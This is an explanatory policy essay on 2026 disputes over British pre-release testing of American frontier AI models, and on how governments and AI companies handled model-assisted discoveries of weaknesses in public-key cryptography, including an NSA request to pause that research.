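The events of the spring don't fit that policy well. AISI had Mythos Preview in April, about two months before CISA, the agency that protects American civilian networks. The NSA also had it in April, so the official may have meant only that some American agency should go first. The policy may also have begun only with the June order.

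The security reason is also weaker than it sounds. A head start protects American systems if defenders get a model before attackers do, but AISI isn't an attacker. Making it wait would help mainly if the model might leak from Britain. Every extra organisation with access adds some risk, but Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' own security wouldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a hostile country has less need to steal them from the British government.

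Anthropic seems to have complied. It described its new model, Mythos 5.1, as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and said it was working with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model for British testing. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch.

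No known document contains a threat to penalize either company. But an order like June's export controls would have covered AISI's British staff, and Anthropic had already seen a request quickly become an order.

### What a late start costs a tester

AISI has no legal right to test a model, so it gets only the time a developer offers. The table shows how the order of testing changes what each government gets if a developer finishes a model 30 days before its intended release.

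| Arrangement | Days for US agencies | Days for AISI | Developer's total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test at once | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| US agencies take 20 days, then AISI starts | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| US agencies take 30 days, and the launch goes ahead | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Each gets 30 days, one after the other | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A developer that has to choose will probably cut British testing time, because American officials have shown that they can take a model off the market and British officials haven't. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks usually catch only the obvious problems, and ten days is less than half of that. At the weekly pace of AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, ten days would also allow only one or two rounds of fixing and retesting.

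A second tester may find what the first one missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that each government has a 70% chance of finding a particular serious flaw in a full testing window, and that they search independently. Both would then miss it 9% of the time. If a shorter window reduced AISI's chance to 40%, both would miss it 18% of the time, and with no British test, the flaw would be missed 30% of the time. AISI and CAISI have worked closely together and probably share some blind spots, which would make the second test less useful than in this example.

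AISI could still test a model on public sale after its launch, as any customer could, but not Mythos 5.1, which was open only to American organisations. CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations by then, so losing the British tests would leave outsiders relying even more on what Anthropic chose to report about the model.

### Britain's response

The White House soon reversed its ban. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI models before release, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, which covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

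Butcher calls the September request an order and the October change a reinstatement of access. Reuters is more careful, writing that the White House had "requested" that the companies hold back and that they could now share models if they wished. Neither Butcher nor Reuters says whether American agencies still go first or whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1. Still, a British minister had to lobby the US government before a British agency could test a model that its developer might have supplied willingly.

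Narayan's next steps did little to reduce that dependence. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to tell the AI companies that they couldn't be left to regulate themselves, and to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Breaches are reported only after they happen, and international standards would take time to agree, so neither measure would get AISI a model before its launch. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks. Britain would then need American models for daily work as well as for testing, unless it found another supplier.

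The European Union has a stronger legal position, because its AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover a model supplied only to American organisations, even though that restriction is what makes allies most want to test it.

The June block had already shown every allied customer that it could lose access to an American model overnight. Open-weight models are the obvious protection against this, and a tester can study one for as long as necessary. But the best ones are Chinese, and in October Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind American models in cybersecurity. An ally that relied on them would learn about a new hacking ability half a year after the Americans had it. An ally with its own frontier model would not depend on either country, but few allied governments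 could pay to train one, and none could have it ready by the next American launch.

### Reviews of the November models

The reports of the October reversal don't suggest that American agencies gave up their own reviews. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

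If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement in July that developers don't need permission and that officials don't grant it. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what a rejection involved. Two of the "several" could be Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already publicly known. An official who asks a developer to fix something before launch might also call that a rejection.

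His article therefore doesn't show whether the NSA reviewed the big November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. Earlier statements make some American review likely. The official who spoke to Politico in September described a policy covering every new frontier model, and Mythos 5.2 probably also falls under the early access that Anthropic promised government partners in June. Neither statement shows how long any review lasted, which agency ran it, or whether the companies would have released the models if officials had objected.

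### The findings reported in December

The companies next told the government about mathematical discoveries that their unreleased models had helped to make. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced the disclosure, saying that the discoveries affected the security of some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA nevertheless urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

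Most private communication on the internet depends on public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, had warned in September that the difficulty of these problems was a shaky assumption and that AI might overturn it. Officials haven't named the affected algorithms, but they are presumably public-key methods, because those are what the post-quantum standards are meant to replace.

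Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards.

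Many people confused these findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research was about the mathematics behind some of the new standards and had no practical consequences for today's systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail about the unpublished discovery led to increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week. The Financial Times then cited two people familiar with the disclosures who said that RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking, was not compromised.

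Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, so this briefing passed between intelligence services. In September, by contrast, the White House had asked the companies to keep models from a body whose main job is safety testing.

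### Why the warning helps defenders

When a cryptographic method has a mathematical weakness, everyone who uses it has to replace it, because no single maker can issue a patch as one could for a browser. Replacements already exist, so defenders can start switching without knowing how an attack would work, and publishing the details would help attackers more than defenders. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger than it usually is for an unpatched software flaw.

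The secrecy still makes planning harder, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are affected can't easily decide what to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government doesn't approve, but it didn't claim that anyone had weakened them. It also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, for systems that can't yet change.

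The people who know most about the findings have also given themselves the shortest deadlines.

| Who must move to post-quantum methods | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, critical systems | Before the rest of their systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, everything else | First half of 2027 |
| US government, most important systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| British organisations, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
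| US government, everything else | 2035 |

The two companies had planned to finish several years later. The change suggests they take the findings seriously. However, a young technology company can replace its systems faster than a health service can, and these companies' systems hold models that foreign spies would like to steal. Whitehouse didn't bring the British dates forward, but said they "aren't optional". NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advised organisations that cryptography was changing faster than they were used to and that their plans had to keep pace.

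### What the NSA learns

The NSA also reads other countries' communications, and early notice of a weakness helps it do so. The agency warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". American intelligence agencies could likewise use such capabilities to decrypt messages they have already intercepted.

This advantage lasts longer than one from a software flaw because intercepted messages can be stored. A patch usually ends an agency's ability to use a flaw, but anyone who recorded messages before a move to new encryption could still decrypt them if the old method failed. An agency that knew which methods were weak would also know which intercepted traffic was worth keeping.

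Nobody has reported that the NSA has used the findings in this way, and it may not be possible yet. According to VandeHei, the companies haven't cracked encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA also told the whole world to change its encryption, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. If it cared only about reading foreign governments' messages, it would have done better to say nothing, because those governments can follow the advice too.

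We can't tell how long the NSA's head start lasted, partly because the companies won't publish their discovery dates. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their faster-than-expected progress with the government since the summer. If those talks began by 22 September, the last day of summer, officials had at least ten weeks' notice before the 2 December warning, more than twice the 30 days in the June order. But the early talks may have been about general progress, and the companies may have reported the specific weaknesses later.

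### The request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the story, which relied on unnamed people and placed the request some weeks earlier. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it at the time. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. This partly corroborates the Times story, though the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

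VandeHei gives one reason for the request, a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. If Irving is right about the companies' security, this is a serious worry, and not producing the results would prevent their theft.

But the request would also have increased the NSA's lead over outsiders, whether or not officials wanted that. According to the Times, the agency had spent recent months using AI to run its own stress tests of cryptographic standards, and had closely guarded the results. A full pause would have stopped the companies' research while the NSA's continued. The small-team arrangement would have let the companies carry on, but the NSA could have seen any new weakness before almost anyone else.

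The companies seem to have accepted some limits but not a general pause. In their joint statement, they announced no pause, defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as "best practice", and pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. But they promised new safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI may have gone further. The Information, which Faisal cites, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, barred his staff in mid-November from using the company's models for mathematics that might break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA, or he may have reached the same view himself.

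Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known argument against slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about *disclosing* a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports the first, particularly when defenders need time to respond. She opposes the second because people have good reason to trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America wouldn't stop an adversary from making them. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses.)

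Her argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. If American models are some months ahead of foreign ones, a pause might delay an adversary's discovery by about that long, and defenders could use the time to replace weak systems. It would do nothing against an adversary already close to the same result, and American defenders would then learn of the danger later than they could have. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved has the information to judge which case is more likely.

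Goldwasser also credits much of cryptography's strength to open inquiry and independent review, which secret work inside two companies doesn't provide. Anthropic partly addressed this with its November research by showing the results to outside cryptographers, as well as the government, before publishing them. The joint statement doesn't mention any such review of the unpublished weaknesses. A few trusted outside experts could check the official view that the threat isn't immediate, without the companies having to publish their methods.
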